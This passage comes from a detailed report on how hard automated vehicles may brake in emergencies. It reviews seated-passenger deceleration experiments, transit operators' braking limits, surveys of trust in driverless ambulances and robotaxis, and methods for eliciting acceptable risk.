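| Tilted back less than 12° | Yes | 0.40 g | 0.33 g |
| Tilted back less than 12° | No | 0.35 g | 0.30 g |

The best result, 0.36 g, therefore requires a steeply tilted seat and a footrest. It is based on only 24 runs by 12 of the 60 participants. Facing forwards also helped. In another experiment, people whose seats pointed 15° or 30° to the left came off them at lower decelerations, probably because they could not brace their feet directly against the motion.

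Jacobs's 84% is the share of passengers who stayed on the seat, whatever they thought of the stop, so it does not measure acceptance. At the same level, about one passenger in six would start to slide off. The choice of 84% again follows the statistical convention of one standard deviation, and nobody had asked the public whether one in six was tolerable. That rate might be tolerable if the alternative were a crash at full speed, but certainly not for a false alarm.

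An earlier study had suggested that passengers could stay seated under much harder braking. Abernethy, Plank and colleagues (1977), in *Effects of Deceleration and Rate of Deceleration on Live Seated Human Subjects*, tested very large men and very small women and estimated a maximum of 0.47 g for people facing forwards. Jacobs found that the seat sensors in such experiments responded late. While the sensor lagged, the van went on braking harder, so the recorded deceleration was too high:

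error = jerk × delay

Jacobs measured the delay by filming participants at 64 frames per second, with a lamp in view that went out when the sensor opened. In the runs most like the earlier study, the delay averaged 0.16 seconds. Jacobs estimated the jerk in that study at 1.75 g per second, which gives an error of 0.28 g. Correcting for this lowered the earlier study's average from 0.55 g to 0.29 g (the rounded figures give 0.27 g). Jacobs did not recalculate the 0.47 g estimate for 84% of passengers, but subtracting the same amount would leave about 0.2 g.

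The delay also explains why people seemed able to stay seated under harder braking when it built up quickly. In the uncorrected data, the limit was 0.38 g when braking built up slowly and 0.49 g when it built up quickly. After the correction, the limits were 0.29, 0.29 and 0.30 g at the three levels of jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) that Jacobs tested. Jacobs concluded that emergency standards for seated passengers need not limit jerk.

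Passengers still found higher jerk less comfortable. On a scale from 1 (very comfortable) to 7 (very uncomfortable), the average rating rose from 3.5 at the lowest jerk to 5.2 at the highest. De Winkel and colleagues found a slight preference for higher jerk in their simulator, but their pushes ended almost at once, whereas the van kept braking. Part of the discomfort in the van may come from this sustained braking, because a stop that reaches 0.8 g sooner also holds people near 0.8 g for longer.

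Powell and Palacín (2015) explain in *Passenger Stability Within Moving Railway Vehicles* that muscles take about 0.12 seconds to begin resisting a push, and that the larger body movements people use to keep their balance take about a second. If braking builds up faster than this, a standing passenger topples at a lower deceleration. A driverless bus therefore needs a jerk limit in an emergency whenever someone is standing, but a vehicle with only seated passengers may not.

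### The limits that operators chose

Hoberock lists normal and emergency braking limits for three American systems, and Powell and Palacín do the same for British trains and trams. The table shows some of these limits, converted to g.

| System | Ordinary braking | Emergency braking | Emergency ÷ ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART trains, San Francisco | 0.15 g | 0.15 g | 1.0 |
| London Underground, 1992 stock | 0.12 g | 0.14 g | 1.2 |
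| Pendolino intercity train | 0.09 g | 0.12 g | 1.3 |
| Tyne and Wear Metro | 0.12 g | 0.21 g | 1.8 |
| Sheffield tram | 0.15 g | 0.31 g | 2.0 |
| AIRTRANS, Dallas–Fort Worth airport | 0.12 g | 0.28 g | 2.4 |
| Morgantown driverless vehicles, West Virginia | 0.14 g | 0.33 g | 2.4 |

Engineers largely agree about ordinary braking, with every value between 0.09 and 0.15 g. This is close to the 0.11 to 0.15 g that *Acceleration and Comfort in Public Ground Transportation* (Gebhard, 1970) derived from passengers' ratings. The emergency values differ by a factor of almost three, and the sources do not always agree on them (Jacobs gives 0.16 to 0.22 g for AIRTRANS). Powell and Palacín remark that it is often unclear where the safety figures in train specifications come from.

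Some of the variation makes sense, because a tram shares the street with pedestrians and cars and so has more reason to stop quickly than an intercity train on a fenced line. But harder braking also makes its passengers more likely to fall. In Hirshfeld's 1932 experiments, people standing without support on a moving platform lost their balance at an average of 0.13 g when the motion matched facing forwards in a braking vehicle. Even those holding a vertical pole, who faced the direction of acceleration, lost their balance at 0.27 g, which is less than the Sheffield tram's emergency braking. British operators told Powell and Palacín that they use the strongest emergency brakes only as a last resort, because in their experience the risk of injury is high.

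People accept harder braking in cars. Recordings of ordinary drivers also suggest this, and Gebhard put the difference at about 0.10 g. In a 1940 study that Hoberock summarises, eight managers from General Motors' proving grounds rated stops from 70 mph. They found 0.27 g comfortable, called 0.43 g severe enough to be an emergency stop, and reached 0.61 g with the brakes in their best condition. Modern passengers also have seat belts, so the deceleration at which people slide off a bench does not limit how hard a car can brake. A company that runs self-driving taxis and driverless buses cannot use one emergency limit for both. A bus might even need different limits depending on whether anyone is standing.

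### Whether people want an AI in charge

These numbers don't depend on who or what applies the brakes. Whether people would let an AI do it is a separate question, and some evidence suggests that they trust automation less in urgent situations.

In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan. Respondents imagined working aboard an ambulance that could drive without anyone touching the wheel or pedals. They rated it on seven-point scales, once for non-emergency and once for emergency driving.

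In the emergency condition, respondents were less willing to ride in the ambulance, trusted it less, felt more anxious and thought it less useful for safety. The researchers divided each average change by the standard deviation of individual changes. By this measure, perceived usefulness for safety fell by 0.55 and anxiety rose by 0.63. The test result for willingness to ride implies a fall of about 0.79, the largest of the three. These shifts are substantial, although respondents' average trust in self-driving vehicles generally was only 3.3 out of 7 to begin with.

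Ten of the 34 wrote about the difficulties of emergency driving, such as unpredictable road users and the need for human judgement. Nine doubted that the system could recognise situations reliably. Only one had ever ridden in a highly automated vehicle.

Respondents' views on responsibility barely changed between the two conditions. Of the 34 respondents, 21 said the crew on board would be most responsible for a crash in the non-emergency condition, and 19 said so in the emergency condition. The rest chose the manufacturer or driving system, or the fire department. Thirty gave the same answer both times, and 26 of them also assigned the same share of responsibility. The 18 who chose the crew both times gave it about 85% of the responsibility, even though the crew would not be driving. One respondent refused to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash. A designer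 who hears that a crew does not want the AI in charge should therefore find out whether they distrust its driving or fear being blamed for it.

The comparison is weakened by the order of the questions, because the questionnaire always asked about non-emergency driving first. Someone who has just given a 4 for trust and then sees the same question with the word "emergency" in it may assume that the answer ought to change. For responsibility, people could instead have repeated their first answer to appear consistent. Showing the emergency question first to half of the respondents would have revealed either effect.

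In the survey, "emergency" meant an ambulance on an urgent call, which may drive for many minutes under special traffic rules and could be driven by a trained human instead. In the half second before a collision, there is no time for a human to take over, so lower trust in a self-driving ambulance does not mean that the same people would want to switch off automatic braking.

Patients seem reluctant as well. Winter, Keebler and colleagues, in *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Driverless Ambulances* (2018), compared people's willingness to ride in an autonomous ambulance and a conventional one. According to the universities' announcement, republished by Medical Xpress (2017), the research included three studies with 1,028 US adults. About half were less willing to ride in the automated ambulance, even though it came with two paramedics to care for them instead of one. Women were generally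 less willing than men. In Florida Tech's *New Study Shows Skepticism About Driverless Ambulances* (2017), Winter suggested that people are reluctant partly because a driverless vehicle arriving during a heart attack would be one more unexpected event and could add to the stress.

This comparison of human and automated drivers does not include a routine trip, so we can't tell whether the emergency makes patients more wary of automation or whether they would be just as wary of a driverless taxi to the supermarket. If the problem is unfamiliarity, as Winter's explanation implies, the reluctance may fade once people have taken a few ordinary rides.

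Whether people want control also depends on whom the AI would harm. Ju and Kim (2024), in *Willingness to take responsibility*, studied cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. They gave 250 people a video survey and another 250 a text survey about a crash in which the car would sacrifice either the driver or a group of pedestrians unless the driver intervened. When the car was going to sacrifice the driver, 88.2% chose to take over, compared with 59.4% when it was going to sacrifice the pedestrians. Ju and Kim note that drivers may hesitate because they do not bear full responsibility until the deadline for taking over has passed.

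Around four in ten respondents would have left the car in charge while it drove into pedestrians. Some of them may have wanted to avoid danger to themselves or blame for the outcome, so their answer does not necessarily mean they approved of the car's choice. A question such as "should the car or the driver decide in an emergency?" would have hidden the difference between the two cases.

### Warnings and explanations

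A warning might make a hard stop easier to accept, or at least easier to withstand. Jacobs tested this in a pilot experiment with two members of the project's staff. On some runs a colleague told them that the van was about to stop. When they had a footrest, they stayed seated under significantly harder braking if they had been warned, but the warning made no significant difference without one. Results from two people who knew the purpose of the experiment are weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible, because a person who expects a stop still needs something to push against.

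Hirshfeld tested a physical warning in which the platform accelerated gently for three seconds before the main acceleration. People lost their balance at 0.168 g on average, compared with 0.165 g without the gentle start. Holding a pole made far more difference, raising the average to 0.27 g. If a driverless bus detects a hazard a few seconds ahead, telling standing passengers to hold on may therefore be more useful than easing into the stop, though there is no time for either when a child runs out directly in front of the bus.

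Warnings of this kind help passengers physically, but acceptance seems to depend more on whether passengers understand why the car is braking. In the track study by Carlowitz and colleagues, the passengers who accepted harder braking for an unexpected pedestrian could see the reason for it. A passenger who is looking at a phone, or whose view is blocked by a parked van, feels the same stop without seeing the reason.

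The car could give the reason itself, but an explanation may also expose its mistakes. *A Transparency Paradox* (2024) gave passengers either abstract or specific explanations of an automated car's decisions, and varied how often the car misperceived its surroundings. Passengers pressed a button on a steering wheel when an explanation or a decision made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. The number of presses when explanations were specific and perception errors were frequent differed significantly from the number in every other condition. There was no significant difference between abstract explanations and specific ones with few errors. The accuracy of the car's perception therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount of detail.

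However, button presses were a poor substitute for asking passengers how they felt. Presses had correlations of only −0.31 with perceived safety and 0.31 with anxiety, so each accounted for about 10% of the variation in presses. Someone testing explanations for emergency braking should ask passengers afterwards what they thought had happened. The tests should also include unnecessary stops, because an explanation that makes people accept every hard stop would make the system's errors harder to notice.

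### Studying emergencies without causing one

Jacobs's safety precautions show why researchers find it hard to reproduce an emergency. A doctor examined every participant. Each wore a helmet and a baseball catcher's chest protector, signed a form describing the braking, and could withdraw at any time. Three engineers from outside the project reviewed the equipment and noticed that a complete stop could cause whiplash, so the driver released the brakes just before the van came to rest, and nobody was hurt.

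These measures were sensible, but each made the test less like an emergency. Participants who have read the consent form expect the stop, and protective clothing gives them less reason to fear it. The recruitment notice asked for adults under 60, and the study left out the passengers most at risk: children, disabled people and anyone standing. Jacobs warned that truly unprepared passengers might come off their seats at lower decelerations, and that limits for the general population would probably be lower too.

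Computer models can stand in for people when testing them would be wrong. *Passenger Simulation to Determine Safety Limits During Emergency Decelerations* (2002) used a simple mathematical model of one seated, unrestrained passenger and found that age and sex made a large difference, with older women the most easily endangered. But models need to be checked against real people. In earlier work that Jacobs reviews, a dummy was dislodged at 0.94 g and a computer model of a large man left its seat at 0.56 g. Half of Jacobs's own participants in ordinary seats without footrests had come off their seats by 0.35 g. A transit operator who relied on the dummy result would have allowed braking hard enough to throw most passengers from their seats.

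Researchers can use a driving simulator with a sudden hazard to study whether the survivors of a hard stop would think it was justified, which no model of the body can predict. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi propose letting fire staff experience a self-driving ambulance in virtual reality, and their group has already built an emergency driving simulator with the Himeji fire bureau. The staff would then at least be judging a simulated ride instead of an imagined one. A simulator can also show what happens if the vehicle brakes too gently, which no track test can do safely, but participants will still know that nobody can die.

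Staged events on a track, such as a soft dummy crossing in front of the car, add real motion. Their main weakness is that surprise wears off. In their simulator study, Van Elburg and colleagues began with two runs without a pedestrian, then repeated those conditions and added two runs with a pedestrian. By the last run, participants knew that someone might step into the road. A researcher who wants to study real surprise may get only one useful stop from each participant, and so would need many more people than the studies of ordinary comfort recruited.

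Interviews after real events are the only method that captures a passenger's reaction to real danger, but they are also the least controlled. Companies that run self-driving taxis could interview passengers soon after an emergency stop, because memories of a frightening few seconds are unreliable, and compare their accounts with the vehicle's record of its speed, braking and surroundings. Knowing the outcome will also affect passengers' answers, since almost any braking seems acceptable to someone who has just watched a child walk away unharmed. Interviewers therefore also need to speak to passengers whose car braked just as hard for something harmless, such as a plastic bag.

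## Asking people: surveys, scenarios and choice experiments

Researchers can ask thousands of people about emergencies cheaply and without endangering anyone, but the answers can change a great deal with the wording of the questions.

### Three ways to ask

The simplest method is a direct rating, in which respondents place something on a scale. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Seven percent said extremely or very comfortable, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 71% not too or not at all comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

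This result covers driverless cars in general, so a designer can't learn from it what people want at a red light or when a child runs into the road. A researcher could write a version of the question for each situation and give each version to a random half of the respondents. Nobody would see both versions, which avoids the weakness of the Japanese ambulance survey, where the emergency questions always came second.

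A scenario survey does the same with several details at once. The researcher writes a short description with gaps, and a computer fills each gap at random:

*You are in a self-driving car at [30 / 50] km/h when [a traffic light turns red / a child runs into the road]. The car brakes [gently / firmly / very hard]. You [can / cannot] see why. Is this acceptable?*

This produces 24 versions. Because the gaps are filled at random, the people who read about the child are similar on average to those who read about the traffic light, and they get the same mix of speeds, braking and views. Any difference in acceptance beyond sampling error therefore comes from the situation. The researcher can also check whether very hard braking puts off fewer people when there is a child in the road than at a traffic light, which separate questions about braking and about emergencies would not show.

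Researchers can also present scenarios as videos. In Gill and Bigazzi's *Perceived Safety and Comfort of Pedestrian Interactions with Self-driving Vehicles* (2023), 1,133 people in British Columbia watched eight videos. According to UBC Applied Science's *B.C. split on safety of self-driving cars*, 41% of participants thought pedestrians were less safe and comfortable around self-driving cars than around conventional ones, 34% thought the opposite, and 25% leaned neither way, a division that an average score could have hidden.

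In a choice experiment, respondents pick between options that differ in several attributes, so they have to give something up. Suppose a car can brake gently (2 m/s²), with a 5% chance of hitting an object ahead, or hard (6 m/s²), with a 1% chance. The researcher assumes that people attach a value to each option:

value = −(b × deceleration) − (c × chance of collision in %)

The probability of choosing hard braking is then:

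P(hard) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(value of hard − value of gentle)))

In this invented example, b is 0.5 throughout, while c depends on what is in the road.

| Object in the road | c | Value of gentle braking | Value of hard braking | Share choosing hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cardboard box (routine) | 0.1 | −1.5 | −3.1 | 17% |
| Child (emergency) | 1.5 | −8.5 | −4.5 | 98% |

Dividing c by b gives the extra braking these passengers would accept to cut the chance of a collision by one percentage point, which is 0.2 m/s² for the box and 3 m/s² for the child. Both options in a question share the same situation, so a fixed number of points added for "emergency" would cancel out when the model compares their values. The researcher has to let the emergency change the weights instead.

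### From yes-or-no answers to a braking limit

When people answer yes or no, a common model of the acceptance share is the logistic curve:

P(accept) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(α − βd)))

Here d is deceleration in m/s², and β controls how quickly acceptance falls as braking gets harder. The value of α depends on the context, and a higher α means that people accept harder braking. Half of passengers accept a stop when α − βd is zero, so the 50% threshold is α ÷ β. For any other acceptance share p, the threshold is:

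d = (α − ln(p ÷ (1 − p))) ÷ β

For 84%, the share that Matsui used for Japanese trains, the logarithm is 1.66. With invented values of β = 2, α = 4 for routine driving and α = 10 for an emergency, the thresholds are:

| Acceptance share | Routine | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 m/s² | 5.00 m/s² |
| 84% | 1.17 m/s² | 4.17 m/s² |

To estimate α and β, a researcher needs to know the deceleration, the context and whether the person accepted the stop for each judgement. If 73% of passengers accept a routine stop at 1.5 m/s² and 27% accept one at 2.5 m/s², the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), are 1 and −1. The log-odds fall by 2 when deceleration rises by 1 m/s², so β is 2, and α is 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4. With real data, software finds the values of α and β that make the recorded answers most likely.

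The track studies suggest that the stops need to cover a wide range of decelerations. If each person judges several stops, one person's answers will resemble each other, and the analysis has to allow for this or the estimates will look more precise than they are. Few people know what 2 m/s² feels like, so passengers should feel the braking in a car or simulator, even if the researcher describes the emergency in words.

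Leaving out the context produces a limit that is wrong for both situations. Suppose equal numbers of people judge stops at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 m/s² in each context, and an analyst fits one curve to all the answers. The 50% threshold is then 3.5 m/s², which only 5% of passengers accept at a red light and 95% accept in an emergency. The 84% threshold is about 1.64 m/s², which only 67% accept at a red light. In an emergency, a car braking at that rate would need 59 metres to stop from 50 km/h, instead of 23 metres at 4.17 m/s². The fitted β also drops from 2 to about 0.9, so passengers seem to disagree much more than they do.

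Even with the context included, the model assumes that acceptance falls equally steeply in both situations as braking gets harder. A researcher can test this by estimating a separate β for each situation. The model also assumes that gentler braking is always at least as acceptable, which is false if the car would then hit the child. The researcher therefore has to state in the question what happens at each level of braking, or hold the outcome constant.

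### Thirty risks and how much safer they should be

Starr had used accident statistics to work out what risks society accepts. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and three colleagues asked people directly. Their 76 participants, who were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation in Oregon, and some of the members' husbands, judged 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) describes the study and reports a replication.

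One group rated each item's risk of death and ignored its benefits, while the other rated its benefits and ignored the risk. Both groups used magnitude estimation, as in the simulator study of pushes, and gave the least risky (or least beneficial) item a 10. Everyone then said whether each item's present risk was acceptable, could be higher or was too high, and by what factor it would have to change. Dividing the perceived risk by this factor gave the acceptable risk. In the repeat study, for example, motor vehicles scored 50 for risk, and the group that had rated risks wanted them 7.9 times safer on average, so the acceptable risk was 50 ÷ 7.9, or 6.3.

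In 1978, participants judged the present risk too high in about half of cases, acceptable in 40%, and lower than it needed to be in 10%. Perceived risk was only weakly related to perceived benefit, but acceptable risk was somewhat higher for more beneficial activities, with correlations of 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. This fits the idea that people accept more risk when more is at stake, as in an emergency.

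Participants also rated each risk on nine characteristics, such as whether people took it voluntarily and could control it. Two dimensions explained most of the pattern: how much dread a risk inspires, and how new and poorly understood it is. A self-driving car is new, and its passengers have little control over it, so people may judge it more harshly than its accident record alone would justify.

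Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in 2013 and analysed answers from 75 people. These participants ranked the risks in much the same order as the 1978 participants had (a rank correlation of 0.83), but acceptable risk was no longer significantly correlated with benefit (−0.12 and −0.19). They now considered the risk too high in only 26% of their judgements. They gave handguns the highest risk score, 77, yet on average wanted almost no reduction.

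The later result shows that people's ranking of dangers is more stable than their answers about how much safer something should be. The earlier result was not necessarily wrong, because real risks had changed since 1978 and the later participants were more varied. Both studies compared whole activities, so neither tested whether one person accepts more risk from the same car when a child is in danger.

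### How safe a self-driving car has to be

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) introduced a way to find out how much safer people want self-driving cars to be without asking them for a number. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) extended it to South Korea, analysing answers from 549 Koreans along with the 499 Chinese responses from the first study. Each participant was randomly assigned to either human-driven or self-driving traffic and rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".

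The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance and fitted a curve to the acceptance share at each frequency of death. They compared the frequencies at which the two groups had the same acceptance share. Half of the Koreans accepted about 10 deaths per million people a year from human drivers but only 2.2 from self-driving vehicles, a ratio of 4.5. Averaged over acceptance shares from 30% to 80%, the ratio was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For crashes that only damaged property, it was 3.5 in both countries.

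The absolute numbers are harder to believe. South Korea's actual death rate was about 85 per million a year, more than eight times what half the participants said they would accept from human drivers. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times the accepted one. Yet people in both countries use the roads every day. The ratio is more trustworthy than either number alone if both groups overstated their demands to a similar degree.

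In a separate test of the ratio, Liu and colleagues told 120 Koreans, mostly young, that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average human driver. They accepted its risks about as readily as an earlier group had accepted those of an average human taxi driver (4.61 against 4.62 on a ten-point scale), but reported more fear and dread. Nobody was told that the taxi was two or three times as safe, so the result can't show that five times is necessary.

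*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) first surveyed 1,745 Americans, who used a slider to show how much safer than an average human driver a ride-sharing car would have to be for them to ride in it. A car that was 10% safer would avoid 10% of accidents. Half of the respondents were asked about a self-driving car, and only 11% of that group would ride in one that was 10% safer.

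British results look more favourable. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people for the consultancy DG Cities. The survey used words instead of percentages.

| Safety compared with a competent and careful human driver | Share willing to use the car |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| Equally safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
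| Much safer | About 75% |

A competent and careful driver should be safer than an average one, so "slightly safer" in this survey is a stricter standard than 10% safer in the American one. Yet far more people were willing to use such a car. The surveys were done in different countries and years, but the wording probably matters too, because 10% looks small on a slider that runs to 100%. In a second British survey, in February 2025, support for introducing automated vehicles widely almost doubled if they would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% rather than not at all. That question was about national policy, which people may judge differently from riding in an automated vehicle themselves.

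None of these surveys separates routine driving from emergencies. "Five times as safe" is an average over all driving, and a car could achieve it while doing badly in one kind of emergency. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* similarly argues that fewer deaths per mile are necessary but not sufficient for acceptance, because a good average can conceal "risk hot spots".

### When the question shapes the answer

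Respondents can read a number differently from how the researcher meant it. In Shariff and colleagues' first survey, 50 on the slider meant avoiding half of all accidents. In their second, it meant "safer than 50% of drivers", which is a much lower standard. The researchers suspect that many people had read the first slider this way too. If so, the 11% figure makes the public look harder to satisfy than it is.

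The second version could misrecord what people wanted. Its introduction explained that a car "50% safer" would halve a person's lifetime risk of dying in a crash, from 1 in 600 to 1 in 1,200. A respondent who wanted that and moved the slider to 50 would have been recorded as willing to accept a car no safer than a typical driver.

It also matters which human driver people compare the car with. In the first survey, the typical respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated themselves more highly demanded more of the car. Shariff and colleagues then tested whether correcting this self-image would lower people's demands. They told half of another 1,925 participants that most people overrate their own driving. This group rated themselves about 12 percentile points lower and demanded less of human drivers, but not significantly less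 of self-driving cars. Overconfidence may therefore not explain what people demand of self-driving cars.

People can also misunderstand phrases such as "careful and competent", the legal standard for automated vehicles in Great Britain. In workshops for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), participants found the phrase ambiguous, but they broadly accepted the standard once they understood that it was higher than an average driver's. Some people who rejected an "equally safe" car in the DG Cities survey may therefore have been picturing an average driver.

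The workshop participants naturally described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, rather than casualty statistics. People may therefore find it easier to answer questions about a particular stop or gap than about how many times safer a car should be.

People also have trouble judging very small probabilities. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. The period over which a risk is stated also matters. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) argued in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage* that many motorists left their belts off because the danger on any single trip was too small to worry about. A 1 in 4 million chance of death per trip sounds negligible, but over 40,000 trips it adds up to about 1%.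 Giving only one of these figures influences the answer, so it is safer to show both.

Respondents also need a realistic picture of the alternative. In the DG Cities survey, 92% underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. Their average guess was about 11,400, but the official figure was 29,711. People who underestimate the harm human drivers cause have less reason to want a replacement. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) criticises research for concentrating on how risky people find automated cars and neglecting how risky they find the human drivers around them. Asking the same question about both, as Liu and colleagues did, helps correct this.

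Some respondents will lack settled preferences, as the 1980 report for the US nuclear regulator warned. The instructions for the 1978 study of 30 risks described judging them as "a difficult, if not impossible, task". People without settled preferences may pick the middle of the scale. Researchers can detect this by changing the order or the range of levels for some respondents and by repeating a few questions a week later. If only the scale has changed and the threshold moves from 3 to 5 m/s², the designer should treat it as a range.

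### Asking before and after a ride

People who have used a technology can judge it from experience rather than imagination. In the Pew survey, 40% of those who had ridden in a driverless car were extremely or very comfortable with the idea, compared with 5% of those who had not. But only 5% of adults had ridden in one, and many of them probably already liked the idea. Greater availability doesn't necessarily make people more comfortable with the technology. Zhang and Steinbach, in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation*, found that between 2019 and 2025 US drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains but less comfortable with robotaxis and private self-driving cars.

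Asking the same people before and after a ride avoids comparing people who chose to ride with people who did not. Paddeu, Tsouros and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *A study of users’ preferences after a brief exposure*. They gave 123 people a choice experiment with four options: their own car, an automated taxi used alone or with friends, an automated taxi shared with strangers, and an automated minibus. Participants then spent four or five minutes in a small automated vehicle in a closed car park near Bristol, while actors walked or rode a scooter in front of it. After the ride, participants repeated the choice experiment.

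Participants' favourite option was their own car before the ride and the automated taxi afterwards. Average trust rose from 4.4 to 5.5 out of 7. Comfort with acceleration and braking rose only from 4.7 to 5.0, the smallest change among the five aspects of comfort measured. The vehicle travelled at 8 km/h, so these ratings are weak evidence of how passengers would feel about hard stops.

The detailed trade-offs are less reliable than the change in favourites. Paddeu and colleagues estimated how much people would pay to save an hour of travel, which involves dividing the effect of time by the effect of cost. They describe the effects of cost as statistically significant in one part of the paper and not significant in another. If the cost effects were too weak to measure well, these estimates could be badly wrong.

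Where fully automated vehicles are not allowed on public roads, researchers need some deception to give participants a longer and more natural ride. In *Use of travel time in a shared automated vehicle*, Öztürker, Nordhoff and colleagues (2026) used a "Wizard of Oz" vehicle, in which a hidden human drives while passengers are meant to believe that the car is driving itself. Of the 104 participants, 74% believed it. They took two urban trips, during which they worked or relaxed, and did a choice experiment before and after. Before the rides, they were willing to pay more to shorten a trip in the automated vehicle than one by car or public transport. Afterwards, they were willing to pay less than before to shorten automated trips on which they could work. A designer who had relied only on the first answers would have overestimated how much passengers dislike time in the vehicle, and might have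 chosen a brisker driving style than they wanted.

Public trials show similar shifts. The Next Web (2022) reports that in Project Endeavour, a British trial of automated cars on public roads, the share of participants who agreed that automated vehicles would be safer than human-driven ones rose from 68.3% beforehand to 83.6% afterwards. Participants were far more positive at the start than the American public, and a smooth demonstration can raise confidence more than it should. Future studies could include a control group that answers twice without a ride, or rides in a car with a visible human driver, to separate the effect of automation from the effect of repeating the questions.

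For emergencies, a researcher could combine a real ride with scenarios. Passengers would first say how hard the car may brake at a red light and when a child runs into the road. They would then feel several levels of ordinary braking and answer both questions again. If their limit for the red light rises from 2 to 3 m/s² once they know how 3 m/s² feels, their first limit for the child was probably too low as well, though not necessarily by the same amount.

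## Inferring preferences from behaviour, and why it can contradict what people say

A researcher can look at what people already do instead of asking them what they would accept. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried this with accident statistics and economic data, to find out how much danger from large technologies the public would accept.

Starr assumed that accident records reveal consistent patterns in the deaths a society tolerates, and that these patterns last long enough to predict what it will tolerate later. He then proposed three relationships, which Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote and test:

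- People accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them.
- They seem to use the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick for other risks.
- The risk they accept grows roughly with the third power of the benefit, so an activity that is twice as beneficial can be eight times as dangerous.

The first claim would matter a great deal for self-driving cars, because passengers choose to ride in them but pedestrians have no say in being near them. A designer who believed it might let a car expose its passengers to 1,000 times the risk it poses to pedestrians.

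### Acceptable risk from accident records

Starr's evidence for the third power came partly from American miners, whose accident rates rose roughly with the cube of their hourly wage. Otway and Cohen objected that most of a wage pays for the work rather than the danger. They estimated that a coal miner in 1967 earned about $2 an hour for the work alone. When they subtracted this from the wages, risk rose roughly in proportion to the remainder.

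An invented example shows how much the subtraction matters. Suppose one mine pays $2.70 an hour and another, twice as dangerous, pays $3.40. The second wage is 1.26 times the first, and 1.26 cubed is about 2, so risk seems to rise with the cube of pay. But subtracting $2.00 of ordinary pay from each wage leaves $0.70 and $1.40 for danger, so the payment for danger doubles when the risk does. Even this may overstate the effect of danger on pay, since larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones, although the smaller ones had more accidents.

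Starr also compared the risks and benefits of various activities across society. Otway and Cohen fitted curves to the same data and found that acceptable risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would then multiply the acceptable risk by 3.5 for voluntary activities and by about 64 for involuntary ones. The two curves also cross, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk varies with the level of benefit and is not a constant 1,000.

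The involuntary curve had only three usable points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the utility industry instead and got about $100. They claimed only that a reasonable change of method could move a point a long way, not that their figure was right.

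The comparison with disease has a similar weakness. Car travel became nearly universal as its death rate fell towards that of disease, and Starr took this as a sign that society had judged the risk acceptable. But disposable income grew about fourfold after inflation while car use grew about sevenfold, so many people may have started driving because they could now afford to.

Accident records also show only how many people died, not how dangerous participants thought the activity was at the time. Someone who underestimates a risk has not accepted its true size. Fischhoff and colleagues avoided this problem in their survey of 30 risks by asking people directly how great they thought each risk was.

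### What drivers' braking shows about passengers

Recordings of individual behaviour are closer to what a car designer needs. Hoberock describes a study in which Mortimer and colleagues hid an accelerometer in the boot of a University of Michigan pool car. The drivers knew that an experiment was under way but not what it measured. Over 6,255 miles, the device recorded 8,934 brake applications, of which 35% exceeded 0.15 g and 2.5% exceeded 0.3 g.

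Drivers braked harder than 0.15 g about once every two miles, and harder than 0.3 g about once every 28 miles. The automated transit systems in Hoberock's survey, by contrast, kept ordinary braking to roughly 0.15 g.

The percentages count brake applications, not people, so the 35% is not the share of people who find the braking acceptable. A few people who drove a lot could account for most of the hard stops. Mortimer did not report the driving conditions, and Hoberock could not tell whether anyone had corrected for hills. Hills affect the readings because an accelerometer registers about 0.05 g on a 5% downhill slope even at constant speed.

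The recordings are also weak evidence about what the drivers wanted. Some of the 220 or so stops above 0.3 g were probably emergencies, and others may have followed a moment's inattention. A driver who looks up late may need to brake at 0.35 g, even if they would have preferred a gentler stop. Gentle braking is ambiguous too, because drivers on an empty road have no reason to brake hard. Drivers also know when a stop is coming and have a steering wheel to hold, while passengers may have neither advantage.

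Hoberock was suspicious of questionnaires. He argued that a person who regularly brakes hard in their own car might still tick an eighth of g as the limit of comfort, and that nobody had shown that ratings from a short test ride predict what people tolerate on a daily commute. He would have preferred to know how many people choose a fast, uncomfortable service over a slow, comfortable one between the same two places.

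Such a comparison would show whether passengers think the time saved is worth the discomfort, but not that they like the braking. If most commuters chose the fast service and complained about it every day, the operator would be right to keep it running and to make it smoother.

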